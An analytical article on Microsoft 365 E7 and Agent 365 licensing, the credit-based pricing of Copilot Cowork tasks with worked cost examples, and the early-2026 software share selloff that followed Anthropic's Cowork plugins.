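Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* also lists advanced features of Purview, Defender and Intune. Defender detects attacks, and Intune manages an organisation's computers and phones. These features have no separate price in the sums, and most seem to come with E5 or Agent 365.

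Over the summer, Microsoft added more device management tools to E5, and so to E7. E5 also now includes Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, with a monthly allowance of 400 computing units per 1,000 users. SAMexpert doubts that this would last a busy security team a week. Microsoft plans to charge $6 for each extra unit, but had not started by June.

### What the bundle saves

When E7 went on sale in May, E5 still cost 57 dollars. Microsoft (2025) had announced a price rise the previous December, citing new AI, security and management features, and the price list from Microsoft (2026) shows E5 rising to 60 dollars on 1 July. In May, the parts cost 114 dollars separately, so E7 saved 15 dollars, or 13%. The 117-dollar total that Kahn reported in March used the July price, at which E7 saves 18 dollars, or 15%.

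Existing customers keep their old prices until they renew, so some still pay 57 dollars for E5. Microsoft left E7 at 99 dollars when it raised the price of E5, which narrowed the price gap between them. Similarly, in 2022 it raised E3 from 32 to 36 dollars but kept E5 at 57 to encourage customers to upgrade, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Commercial Subscriptions to See a Price Hike*.

For 1,000 users, E7 costs 1,188,000 dollars a year at list price, against 1,404,000 for the four parts. The saving of 216,000 dollars is real only for a firm that would otherwise have bought all four:

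| What the firm would otherwise buy | Price per user per month | Yearly effect of choosing E7 for 1,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E5 only | 60 dollars | Costs 468,000 dollars more |
| E5 and Copilot | 90 dollars | Costs 108,000 dollars more |
| E5, Copilot and the Entra Suite | 102 dollars | Saves 36,000 dollars |
| E5, Copilot and Agent 365 | 105 dollars | Saves 72,000 dollars |
| All four | 117 dollars | Saves 216,000 dollars |

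A firm that already pays for E5 and Copilot can therefore get two other products, worth 27 dollars, for 9 dollars more. That is a good deal if the firm needs either product, but otherwise it spends an extra 108,000 dollars a year on software it doesn't use.

The saving may also be smaller than Microsoft calculates. SAMexpert says E5 customers can get a special, unpublished price for the Entra Suite. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available*, puts the saving at 15 dollars per user, or 28% of the cost of adding the other three products to E5. Those figures would fit an Entra Suite price of about 9 dollars instead of 12. If E5 customers do pay that price, a firm that wants E5, Copilot and the Entra Suite would pay 99 dollars per user whether it bought them separately or bought E7.

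Until 31 December 2026, firms that buy through Microsoft's resellers can get 10% off a one-year E7 subscription from 10 seats and 15% off from 100 seats. With the larger discount, E7 costs 84.15 dollars, less than E5 and Copilot together at list price. But Microsoft has often discounted Copilot too, so buyers should compare actual quotes for both options.

SAMexpert, which advises customers on Microsoft contracts, warns that discounts in larger agreements often shrink over time. It has seen sales teams set the first-year price of E7 close to what a customer already pays, with the price approaching the full rate by the fifth year. It recommends asking for the total cost over the term, including the last year at list price.

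### How Agent 365 works

Agent 365 is the only entirely new product in the bundle. It gives IT and security staff one place to see and control the agents their organisation uses, but it doesn't build or run agents.

Spataro told Kahn that the idea came from realising that companies could manage agents with the tools they already used for staff. "AI agents are as subject to phishing attacks as people are," he said. Miller describes Agent 365 as a set of features spread across existing products, not as a separate service.

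Suppose an employee builds an agent that answers customers' warranty questions, then leaves the company. Agent 365 gives the IT department several ways to deal with it:

- The registry lists the agent. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Microsoft says that the product builds this inventory automatically and collects data on adoption and security risks, so the department can see that the agent exists and whether anyone still uses it.
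- Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-ins, gives the agent its own identity in the company directory. An administrator can then limit it to the warranty files and apply access rules like those for staff.
- Purview records what the agent does, and the agent inherits the sensitivity labels on the files it uses.
- Defender looks for attacks on the agent, such as attempts to manipulate its prompts.

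Agent 365 covers agents that have their own access and agents that use a person's access. Cowork uses its user's access, so separate identities matter more for agents with an ongoing role, such as Autopilot. Separate identities also fit Sherlock's suggestion that companies treat an agent like a new employee.

Agent 365 also handles agents from other vendors. *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available* (carolinestanford, 2026), Microsoft's release post, says the product covers agents in outside software, in the cloud and on users' computers. Developers can connect agents they built with other companies' tools, including OpenAI's. By October, the programming agents OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were adopting a Microsoft system that limits what agents can do on a computer and reports to Agent 365.

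Every Microsoft cloud customer gets agent identities, a basic inventory, simple usage figures and core administrative controls for free. The 15-dollar licence adds more detailed analysis, access policies, threat detection and data protection. Some of these paid features were existing protections for agents that Microsoft moved from its Defender products to the Agent 365 licence on 1 July. Others were unfinished, including Defender's protection for running agents, which was still in preview in June.

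Microsoft currently charges for the people who work with agents, not for each agent, but that could change. Before the launch, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Microsoft officials expected agents to need licences much as employees do, since an agent may have its own email, storage and Teams accounts. Licensing agents would protect Microsoft's income if companies used them for work they now hire people to do.

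Microsoft said in March that tens of millions of agents had appeared in the Agent 365 registry in two months. It put the number at nearly 40 million in July and more than 50 million in October.

These figures count agents, not the work they do. SAMexpert notes that an agent consisting of a single prompt counts the same as one that a whole department relies on. In March, Microsoft could see more than 500,000 agents inside the company. Together they produced about 65,000 responses a day for employees, so at least five in six agents probably produced none on a typical day.

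### How analysts judged E7

On the day of the announcement, *Microsoft Agent 365 a Promising Work in Progress* (Goss, Martí and Wilson, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, called the product incomplete and advised customers to put off buying licences until it matured. Office Watch cites Gartner's view that Agent 365 had "limited net new functionality" to justify its price, and that most knowledge workers would get questionable value from E7.

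According to Windows Central, Gartner also criticised the discount, arguing that "bigger bundles should get bigger discounts". Gartner calculated that E7 cost 13.2% less than its parts, compared with 14.5% for E3 and 16.4% for E5, but it used the E5 price from before July. At the new price, E7's discount is about 15%, which weakens the complaint, although the lower Entra Suite price implied by Miller's figures would reduce it to 13%.

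Analysts remained cautious several months after E7 went on sale. In September, Miller recommended a "wait-and-see approach", starting with a small group of employees who already use AI heavily. He had seen little customer interest in the Entra Suite, which Microsoft has sold since 2024. He also expected Microsoft to eventually press customers to buy E7 for everyone, as it had with E5.

SAMexpert thinks 99 dollars is too much for most organisations. Before the announcement, it predicted that Microsoft would need to charge about 85 dollars, close to the price after the 15% discount. It also argues that bundling Copilot will not make it useful to a firm that found no use for it at 30 dollars.

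Miller's advice to start small seems right for most firms, and it is easy to follow because E7 has no minimum number of seats. A firm with 1,000 E5 users that moves only its 100 heaviest AI users to E7 pays $46,800 more a year at list price, compared with $468,000 more if it moves everyone. The case for buying E7 more widely is stronger at a firm that already gives everyone Copilot and needs to control many agents.

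### Sales up to October 2026

Despite these doubts, Microsoft has found buyers. In June, Atos Group, an IT company with 56,000 seats, became the first named customer. Atos is also a Microsoft partner, so SAMexpert did not consider the deal evidence of ordinary demand.

Nadella said on the July results call that hundreds of enterprise customers had bought "millions of seats" in two months (Microsoft, 2026). The largest was the accounting firm EY, with 400,000 employees. By 28 October there were thousands of customers, including BlackRock, Amadeus and Zeiss, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that E7 had "already reached millions of paid seats".

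E7 sold quickly for an expensive product, but Microsoft reported only "millions" of seats in both July and October, so we can't tell how much sales grew between them. Even five million seats would be about 1% of the more than 450 million people on its business subscriptions. Microsoft has not said how many E7 buyers already had Copilot or how much they paid after discounts.

Hood also reported weaker sales of E3 and of products sold individually. She said Microsoft was still adjusting how its sales teams balanced these with newer products such as E7 and Copilot. E7 may therefore have drawn some attention away from Microsoft's ordinary subscriptions.

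E7's commercial price was still 99 dollars in September. The main addition to the range is G7, a version for US government customers. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1*, reported that public bodies using Microsoft's Government Community Cloud could buy it from October 1. Miller wrote in September that Microsoft had not announced a price for G7 and that it would lack many E7 features at first. There was also no date for a version for schools and universities.

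### E7 does not include Cowork use

E7 subscribers pay extra for Cowork. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*, Cowork requires a Copilot licence, which E7 includes, and the customer must also turn on usage-based billing in Copilot Credits. The guidance mentions no free allowance for E7, so E7 subscribers pay for each Cowork task, just as customers who bought E5 and Copilot separately do. Both groups can still use Copilot's ordinary chat and its features in Word and Excel without paying per task.

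The guidance also requires the customer to have Anthropic enabled, but it probably dates from before mid-November because it still describes app building as a Frontier feature.

In March, Microsoft did not present the separate charge as part of the plan. Spataro told Kahn that "customers want per user right now", but added that this might not last. Microsoft announced usage-based billing with Cowork's general release in June. In July, Nadella said that Microsoft had added usage-based billing to Cowork that month and was moving from a per-seat model to "per-seat-plus-consumption".

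In October, Nadella said Microsoft expected that a customer's IT department would usually pay for everyone's subscriptions, while individual business departments would pay for the work their agents did. At a firm with 1,000 E7 users, the IT department would pay $1,188,000 a year at list price, excluding any charges for Cowork tasks.

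## What does a Copilot Cowork task cost?

Microsoft estimates that a simple Cowork task costs $1 to $3, a customer briefing with slides $4 to $7, and a long analysis $7 or more. Since 16 June 2026, customers have paid this on top of the $30 monthly Copilot licence.

### How Microsoft prices a task

Microsoft bills Cowork in Copilot Credits, which cost one US cent each at the pay-as-you-go rate. Microsoft calculates the price of each task from four inputs:

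- Model use: which AI model runs, and for how long.
- Context retrieval: how much Cowork reads from emails, files, meetings and other sources.
- Tool calls: the actions Cowork takes, such as creating a document or scheduling a meeting.
- Runtime: how long the cloud service that runs the agent works on the task.

If the sales manager asks for a briefing based on three years of emails instead of three months, context retrieval costs more. Model use probably costs more too, because the model has to process whatever Cowork finds. The manager can't look up the price in advance. NPI (2026), which advises companies on IT purchases, notes that Microsoft publishes example scenarios but no fixed price per task.

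According to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026), the Copilot licence includes no Cowork use, so even the first task costs credits. Organisations that had used Cowork during the preview got a grace period until 1 July.

Apps built in Cowork cost money to run as well as to build. Microsoft estimates that a simple app takes 250 to 450 credits to build and a complex one takes 700 to 1,350 or more. Running an app then costs 10 to 50 credits a month for a small team and 3,000 to 5,000 credits ($30 to $50) a month for a whole business unit.

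### Light, medium and heavy tasks

Microsoft sorted the tasks it saw during the preview into three types. The ranges below come from Microsoft's launch material. The last column shows the single figures in Microsoft's planning spreadsheet, as reported by Penn (2026), in *How Much Will Microsoft Copilot Cowork Actually Cost?*

| Type | Microsoft's example | Estimated credits | Cost | Spreadsheet figure |
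| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | A weekly status update from emails | 100–300 | $1–$3 | 100 |
| Medium | A briefing and presentation for a customer meeting | 400–700 | $4–$7 | 500 |
| Heavy | A report for leadership on six months of product data | 700 or more | $7 or more | 1,200 |

The spreadsheet's estimate for light tasks uses the lowest credit figure in their range. A company whose light tasks average 200 credits would pay twice that estimate for them.

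Microsoft published two sets of estimates in June. NPI reports that the first Credits Guide put light tasks at 70 to 200 credits and medium ones at 400 to 600. In the July edition, Microsoft raised the minimum for a light task to 100 and lowered the threshold for a heavy one from 1,500 to 700, according to Licensing School's *Scout renamed to Autopilot*. The lower threshold only changed which tasks count as heavy and did not make them cheaper.

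The estimates are also based on weak evidence. The default figures in *Copilot Cowork Estimator*, a calculator for Microsoft's partners, come from Frontier customers' usage up to 27 May, when Cowork was still free. Those customers had no reason to keep a request short or choose a cheaper model, so paying customers may use fewer credits per task.

### A monthly bill for a team of 50

Microsoft's method is to multiply the number of users by the number of tasks of each type and the price of each type. Suppose 50 salespeople each run 24 tasks a month. That is near the low end of the 22 to 38 tasks that Microsoft's model assumes, according to Wilson (2026), in *Copilot Cowork just got a price tag*. The mix of tasks here is invented, and the prices are the spreadsheet's:

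| Type | Tasks per person | Tasks for the team | Credits per task | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 16 | 800 | 100 | $800 |
| Medium | 6 | 300 | 500 | $1,500 |
| Heavy | 2 | 100 | 1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total | 24 | 1,200 | | $3,500 |

That is $70 per person, more than twice the price of the Copilot licence. With $1,500 for the 50 licences, the department pays $5,000 a month, plus its ordinary Microsoft 365 subscriptions.

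Only one task in twelve is heavy, but heavy tasks make up a third of the usage bill, so the estimate depends a lot on their price. Wilson, who works for the IT company Node4, puts a light task at 125 credits, a medium one at 500 and a heavy one at 2,500. At those prices, the same 1,200 tasks cost $5,000 instead of $3,500.

Using a cheaper model lowers the bill, but probably by a smaller percentage than the difference in model prices. Microsoft bases its estimates on Claude Opus 4.8. The Indiana Office of Technology lists Opus 4.8 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15, which is 40% less. The partner calculator recommends Sonnet for light and medium tasks and Opus for heavy ones. If the team follows that advice, its monthly bill falls from $3,500 to $3,040 if model use accounts for half the price of a task, or to $2,580 if it accounts for all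 of it. Microsoft does not publish the actual share, and both figures are correct only if Sonnet needs as many tokens as Opus.

The saving also depends on whether the cheaper model completes the task satisfactorily. On the first assumption, a medium task costs $4 with Sonnet and $5 with Opus. If the manager has to repeat one in five of the Sonnet tasks with Opus, the saving disappears.

On the Indiana list, Opus 5.5, which Cowork gained by September, costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.8. The same task should therefore cost less, unless the user chooses a higher effort level or Cowork splits the work among several subagents.

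### Prepaying and setting limits

With pay-as-you-go, Microsoft bills the organisation at the end of each month for the credits it used. An organisation can instead buy a year's credits in advance. The discount starts at 5% for 300,000 credits and rises to 20% for 300 million, which cost $2.4 million after the discount. Unused credits expire at the end of the year.

The team of 50 would use 4.2 million credits a year, worth $42,000. Buying 3 million of them in advance at a 7% discount, and the rest at the standard rate, would save $2,100, or 5% of the bill. The saving is small and the usage estimates are rough, so a new customer would do better to pay as it goes for a few months before committing to an advance purchase.

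Administrators can limit spending for the whole organisation, for groups and for individual users. According to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*, they do this by creating a spending policy, choosing who it covers and which services those users can use, and setting a monthly limit or leaving spending unlimited. When spending under the policy reaches the limit, its users lose access to those services until the first of the next month. Users can ask for more credits, and administrators can arrange email alerts before spending reaches the limit.

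A group limit can cut off people who haven't reached their individual limits. If each of the 50 salespeople may use 10,000 credits but their group has only 350,000, then 35 people using their full allowance would exhaust the group's credits. The other 15 would lose access even if they had used none.

Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from 1 December for new Copilot Business subscriptions sold through its partners. Copilot Business is for organisations with up to 300 seats. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026) reports a default cap of 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month. Partners can change the cap, or set it to zero to turn the billing off.

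Microsoft says 4,000 credits would cover a month of work for one person: four customer-meeting preparations, four rounds of sorting an inbox, four sales pipeline reviews, two responses to requests for proposals and a pitch deck. This seems optimistic given Microsoft's own estimate of 400 to 700 credits per meeting preparation. Four of those would use 1,600 to 2,800 credits, leaving an average of roughly 110 to 220 for each of the other eleven tasks. That is the price of a light task, which a response to a request for proposals rarely is.

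### What users have reported

The few costs that users have published are broadly in line with Microsoft's ranges. futurework.blog's *New in Cowork* (2026) describes a test in which Cowork analysed a spreadsheet, built a presentation, a document and a web dashboard, drafted several emails and posted in Teams. The job used just over 1,300 credits on Opus 4.8, or about $13. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, the job would pay for itself by saving them 13 minutes, after subtracting the time they spend checking the results.

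Wilson used Cowork heavily during the preview and, with an independent tool, estimated the cost of a month's use at "well into three figures", despite two weeks away from work. Cowork's own /cost command later gave about half as much, and Wilson did not know which figure to believe. Some of the most expensive tasks had failed, including one that produced unusable slides. Wilson observed that clients would ask an agency about a rebate for unusable work, but AI billing doesn't work that way.

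The /cost command gives only an estimate. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork shows task credit use before limits bite* cites Microsoft's warning that the figure is not an authoritative billing record. According to Quickenden (2026), in *How to check your Cowork usage*, Cowork has also had a panel since October that shows users their remaining credits, daily use and the date their allowance resets.

The largest published example comes from Microsoft. At Ignite in November, Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business, showed how he had prepared a conference speech with Copilot. He spent two hours and about 10,000 credits, or $100, on it, according to Shelton's *Meter Made* (2026). Copilot researched and outlined the talk, made the slides and a customer tracker, and coded a 3D demonstration. Althoff also set up an Autopilot agent, so the $100 covers more than Cowork.

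These examples show that a single task can realistically cost $10 or more, but they provide little evidence of what an ordinary employee spends in a month. None of them is an invoice, and the first two date from the preview or the first days after release.

### Is it cheaper than Claude Cowork?

When Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, it said the product was on average 30–40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork with the Microsoft 365 connector. It based this on a June test in which its own teams compared 125 runs of 12 light, medium and heavy prompts about work data, using Opus 4.8 in both products. They calculated Copilot Cowork's costs from variable rates and internal logs, and Claude Cowork's from Anthropic's public API rates (the prices developers pay per token) along with use of the connector.

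Both sides used the same model, so the gap did not come from giving Copilot Cowork a cheaper one. Work IQ is a plausible explanation. Microsoft says in its Credits Guide that doing more of the processing in Work IQ cuts the tokens needed for finding context and using tools by up to 80%. For example, if Work IQ sends Claude the three relevant paragraphs of a long email thread, Claude has less to read than if a connector sends the whole thread. The test gives some reason to think that Copilot Cowork was cheaper for work on Microsoft 365 data at those rates.

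Microsoft's comparison doesn't show which product is cheaper for a particular customer. Microsoft chose the 12 prompts and did not publish them with the claim. If the 125 runs cover both products, each prompt ran only about five times in each, so a few expensive runs could have moved the average. Microsoft also gave no measure of quality, and having to rerun a poor result could cancel the savings.

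The choice of API rates affects the comparison most, because Anthropic also sells Claude through subscriptions, including Team and Enterprise plans. If a task costs $5 in Copilot Cowork, and that is 35% less than in Claude Cowork at Anthropic's API rates, the same task would cost about $7.70 at those rates. But if a subscriber's plan already covers the task, running it in Claude Cowork costs nothing extra, and Copilot Cowork is $5 more expensive. However, Anthropic announced in early June that it would soon bill its newest models by use, even for premium subscribers, according to Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing* (2026), which makes API rates a fairer comparison for those models.

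The test also leaves out the fixed fees. Microsoft's licence costs $30 a month, while *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) gives the price of a Claude licence as $20. A firm that already pays for Copilot can ignore the difference, but one choosing between the two products should run a dozen of its own tasks in both and compare the full bills, especially as both companies' models have changed since June.

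### From per-user pricing to a meter

In March, Microsoft had not announced prices for Cowork, but said that the $30 Copilot licence would include some usage and that customers could buy more, according to The Standard's *Microsoft taps Anthropic for Copilot Cowork in push for AI agents*, a Reuters report. By June, Microsoft had dropped the included usage, and its release announcement did not mention the earlier plan.

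Also in March, Spataro told Kahn that customers wanted to pay per user. Fourteen weeks later, Lamanna called billing by use "the only way to make the model work". He compared it to filling a car at a petrol pump and said no single user licence made sense when people's use of computing power varied so much.

The two statements are compatible, since Spataro was describing what customers wanted and Lamanna was describing what Microsoft could afford to sell. Some people outside Microsoft had expected the change. On the day of the March announcement, Directions on Microsoft (2026) cited sources who said the company was considering a mix of per-user and metered licensing for E7. Customers who planned around the included usage still have a fair complaint, because Microsoft changed the offer before most of them could try the product.

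### Why an agent costs more than a chatbot

An agent resends text to the model at every step. At the listed prices for Opus 4.8, a chat question with 5,000 tokens of text and a 500-token answer costs about 4 cents. If an agent takes 40 steps and the model reads an average of 50,000 tokens at each one, it reads 2 million tokens in total, which cost $10 at the full rate. Providers charge about a tenth as much for text that the model has recently processed, which might reduce the task's cost to around $2. A $30 licence would then cover about 800 chat questions but only about 15 of these tasks. The token counts are invented and Microsoft may pay less than the list price, but the example shows why a flat fee that works for chat can lose money on an agent.

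Microsoft also has to pay Anthropic when Cowork uses Claude. Four days before Cowork's release, Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote that the cost of a second model supplier added to signs that Copilot would move to tiered pricing or to a fee plus usage charges.

Falling token prices may not solve the problem. Shelton cites a Gartner forecast that the model costs of each agent workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028 because agents will use so many more tokens, even as each token gets cheaper. Fortune (2026) described the same pattern in May as "cheaper tokens, bigger bills". It quoted Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who said computing cost far more than his team's employees.

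Other Microsoft products have also moved towards usage-based billing. On 1 June, GitHub Copilot switched to billing by tokens, and some users said their monthly bills had jumped from $39 to more than $3,000, according to Every. ARPU quotes Nadella as telling investors that every per-user business at Microsoft would become "a per-user and usage business".

### Customers' objections

Penn, who works on AI in marketing, called Cowork "blisteringly expensive" for many large companies and found Microsoft's spreadsheet opaque. Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft contracts, thinks some agent work is clearly worth paying for but worries about the total. If one in ten employees at a 6,000-person company did as much with AI each week as Althoff had in his demonstration, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, more than the $2.16 million for Copilot licences for all 6,000 people. Few employees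 are likely to use AI that much every week.

Others object to how quickly credit-based billing is spreading. In *Protect your wallet* (2026), Niiranen, an adviser on Microsoft's business software, counted 14 services that could draw on credits in a single organisation. The Credits Guide had grown from 12 pages to 41 in just over five months. By default, a new spending policy also allows any services that Microsoft adds later, and Niiranen considers it reckless to leave that setting on. Other products could use up the budget a company sets for Cowork.

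Even ordinary Copilot chat can now lead to a charge. Users who reach the licence's usage limit can pay credits to keep using the model they selected, or switch to Auto at no extra cost. Microsoft says most users never reach the limit.

Chris Regan, whose company sells Microsoft products, told Millward that customers' initial shock had subsided and that more of them were asking for Cowork. He said explaining the pricing had also become "a new revenue stream for us".

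Microsoft itself has made a strong argument against charging by use. In September, Nicole Herskowitz, a corporate vice president for Copilot, criticised rivals that do this for everyday AI work, because companies may then give only some employees access. She was defending Copilot's flat fee for simple tasks, but the same problem applies to Cowork, where a sales manager with $40 of credits a month has to decide which customers get a proper briefing.

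## Why did Anthropic's agents unsettle software shares, and did Microsoft's answer help?

In early February 2026, investors sold software shares heavily because they feared that AI agents such as Claude Cowork would undermine the practice of charging for software per user. Microsoft's shares fell too, but most of their decline since mid-January had come a few days earlier, after disappointing results. They fell another 12% in the three weeks after Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork. By December they had recovered most of the loss, though there is little sign that Copilot Cowork caused the recovery.

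### Two releases and a selloff

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January and opened it to its Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January. It added plugins on Friday 30 January, as Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) confirms. The sharpest falls in software shares followed the plugins, though some accounts of the selloff merge the two releases.

The 11 plugins covered work such as sales, finance, marketing and customer support. The one that alarmed investors was for lawyers. It could review documents, flag risks and track compliance, according to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*. It was free and contained no new model, and Anthropic warned that licensed attorneys should review everything it produced.

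Shares in companies that sell information and software to lawyers plunged on Tuesday 3 February. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18%, its British rival RELX fell 14% and LegalZoom fell 19.7%. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments, said investors sometimes react before they have examined the news.

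Shares in other industries fell as well. Easton, Ren and Reinicke report in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* that shares in the Indian IT company Infosys fell 7.1% and those in Xero, which makes accounting software, fell up to 16%. Shares in investment firms that lend to software companies also fell, because a borrower that loses its customers may not repay.

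The selling continued that week. On Thursday, ServiceNow fell 7.6%, Microsoft 5% and Salesforce 4.7%, according to Singh and Ahmed of Reuters. Over the week, Thomson Reuters lost 20%, and the software makers HubSpot, Atlassian and Zscaler each lost more than 16%, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. By mid-month, JPMorgan put the total loss for software companies at about $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

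These totals cover different companies and periods, and they overlap, so they can't be added together:

| Period | Shares covered | Value lost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 February | Software, financial services and asset management | $285 billion | Easton and colleagues |
| Week of 2 February | 164 companies in the same sectors | $611 billion | Advisor Perspectives |
| 28 January to 5 February | S&P 500 software and services index | About $1 trillion | Singh and Ahmed |
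| Up to mid-February | Software companies | Some $2 trillion | JPMorgan, in Fortune |

### How much of it was Anthropic's doing?

The link between the plugins and the share falls is strongest for the legal companies. Their shares started falling before the US market opened on 3 February, traders named the plugins as the reason, and the companies most exposed to the legal plugin were among those that fell furthest. Oddly, the plugins had been public since Friday, so investors had already had all of Monday's trading to react.

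Software shares in general were already falling before the plugins came out on the last trading day of January. A large exchange-traded fund that holds US software shares lost 15% that month, its worst since 2008. Easton and colleagues say the release of Claude Cowork itself had made investors more nervous, but they also mention Google's Project Genie, which hit video-game shares, and weak results. Only 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500 that had reported by then had beaten revenue forecasts, compared with 85% of technology companies overall.

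Investors were also moving money out of technology and into older industries such as energy, and some who had borrowed to invest had to sell quickly. On the Thursday that Microsoft lost 5%, bitcoin lost 13%, a drop that a legal plugin is unlikely to explain.

Microsoft had a problem of its own, as it had spent a record amount on AI while growth in its cloud business slowed. Azure and other cloud services grew by 39%, just short of the 39.4% that analysts expected, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026). Microsoft's shares fell 10% on 29 January, the day after it published its quarterly results, and lost $357 billion in value. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) called this the second-largest one-day loss of value in stock market history.

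Investors had worries beyond the 0.4-point miss, which seems too small to explain a $357 billion loss. Stocktwits' *MSFT Stock Posts Worst Day In 6 Years, Drags Broader Market* reports that about 45% of Microsoft's backlog of contracted revenue came from OpenAI. Microsoft said Azure could have grown by more than 40% if it had not been short of computing capacity, and that it was keeping some capacity for its own applications and research. At least 15 brokerages lowered their price targets for the shares, though nearly all analysts still recommended buying them.

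All this happened the day before Anthropic released the plugins. Microsoft belongs to the S&P 500 software index, and its loss on 29 January makes up roughly a third of the $1 trillion that the index lost by 5 February.

When Copilot Cowork launched, Kahn put the fall in Microsoft's shares since Claude Cowork's debut at more than 14%. That figure needs the same correction. The shares closed at $433.50 on 29 January, according to GeekWire, so they must have stood at about $482 the day before, no lower than in mid-January. By 9 March they had fallen by $73, to about $409, but $48 of that loss came on 29 January, the day after the results. The remaining fall was about 6% over nearly six weeks, and the fear of AI agents probably explains part of it.

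### Why agents threaten software sold by the user

Most business software companies charge per seat, meaning a monthly fee for each person who uses the product. Their revenue therefore depends on how many people their customers employ. Suppose the sales manager's company has 1,000 employees on Microsoft 365 E5 at $60 each. If agents let it manage with 900, Microsoft loses $6,000 a month, even if those 900 like the software as much as ever.

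On the day of the February rout, Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment company Schroders, told Reuters that AI tools let businesses do more with fewer staff, "threatening the traditional model of charging per software user". Gene Munster of Deepwater, an investment firm, later applied the same argument to Microsoft, calling a fall in seats a looming risk.

An agent can also replace some of what the software does. Thomson Reuters sells a legal database, which Claude cannot reproduce, along with tools that automate lawyers' routine work. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* describes the threat as mainly to those tools, which had become a major source of growth. Companies may also use AI to write their own applications instead of renting them. Investors feared this enough to call the selloff the "SaaSpocalypse",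 after software as a service (SaaS), the industry's term for rented software.

The subtlest danger is that an agent comes between a software maker and its customers. A sales manager can ask Claude which contracts are due for renewal this month, and Claude can look up the answer in the employer's sales database. The employer still pays for the database, but its staff rarely open it. The software maker then has fewer chances to sell them anything new, and the employer could switch to a cheaper database without most of them noticing. Anthropic is well placed to come between them because it makes the underlying model. As Easton and colleagues point out, it can compete with established publishers and with legal AI start-ups that build their products on models like Claude.

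None of this had shown up in most companies' sales by February. Share prices fell anyway because they depend on profits expected many years ahead. If a company earns $5 a share and investors will pay 30 times its earnings, the share costs $150. If they lose confidence in the distant future and will pay only 24 times, the price drops to $120 even though earnings haven't changed. Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, thought investors were now paying a lower multiple of earnings for software companies, although he wrote in a note quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was "too soon to tell how useful the new tools will be".

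Thomson Reuters raised its dividend on 5 February and reported results close to expectations, but its shares fell another 5.6%. Ben Snider, Goldman Sachs' chief US equity strategist, said that near-term earnings would often be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk". The pessimists' case was about the next decade, so it was hard to prove or refute in February.

### The software companies' replies

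Software companies and their defenders answered that an agent does not replace the systems it works with. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool*, McCarron said that Claude Cowork is "not a platform" and that it makes individual employees more productive, whereas specialist software connects more systems and stores knowledge from more data. But McCarron conceded that some contract software lacked features Anthropic was now offering.

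That reply was fair in January, when each user's plugins were stored on their own computer. Anthropic said at the time that tools for sharing and managing plugins across a company would follow within weeks, so the advantage was unlikely to last.

Stored data and the difficulty of switching protect Microsoft more than most software companies. A company that leaves Microsoft 365 has to move years of emails and files, rebuild its permissions and retrain everyone. It also has to replace the records and retention rules that its lawyers and auditors rely on for compliance. These obstacles make customers unlikely to leave quickly, but they don't protect Microsoft if customers stay and need fewer seats.

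Many software companies also planned to sell agents themselves. The German business software company SAP argued that agents would help it, and rejected the gloomy view of its industry held by Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir. Winston Weinberg, who runs the legal AI company Harvey, said that Anthropic's announcement had not changed his company's strategy and that Claude remained one of the models its customers used.

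Revenue from per-user pricing can hold steady through some job losses if the remaining users pay more. In the example above, the 1,000 employees on E5 bring Microsoft $60,000 a month. Adding Copilot at $30 raises the price to $90 per user, so 667 users bring in the same amount. The customer could cut a third of its staff before Microsoft's revenue fell, but only if everyone who is left gets Copilot. Microsoft's profit would still be lower because AI costs more to run than email.

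By the end of February, some of the companies whose shares investors had sold off were working with Anthropic. At an event on 24 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Cowork would connect directly to DocuSign, Salesforce and LegalZoom. LegalZoom's shares had lost a fifth of their value in one day three weeks earlier. The chief executive of Thomson Reuters joined a customer panel at the event, and a video showed how the company had rebuilt its legal assistant with Anthropic's tools. Law Gazette took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to connect with established suppliers more than compete with them.

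The partnerships weaken the idea that agents will simply replace specialist software, but the companies that make it may still lose direct contact with their customers. An employee who signs a contract through Claude still uses DocuSign, but sees Claude on the screen.

### The response to Copilot Cowork

Microsoft aimed its 9 March announcement partly at these investors, according to Kahn. Copilot Cowork directly addresses one of their fears, because employees who can hand a long task to an agent inside Microsoft 365 have less reason to do it in Claude. Microsoft then keeps the customer's attention even when the agent runs on another company's model.

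It is a weaker answer to the fear of falling seat numbers. If Cowork does what Microsoft hopes, some customers will need fewer employees and so fewer licences. The usage charges Microsoft introduced in June deal with this better, because Microsoft earns money from each task regardless of how many people the customer employs.

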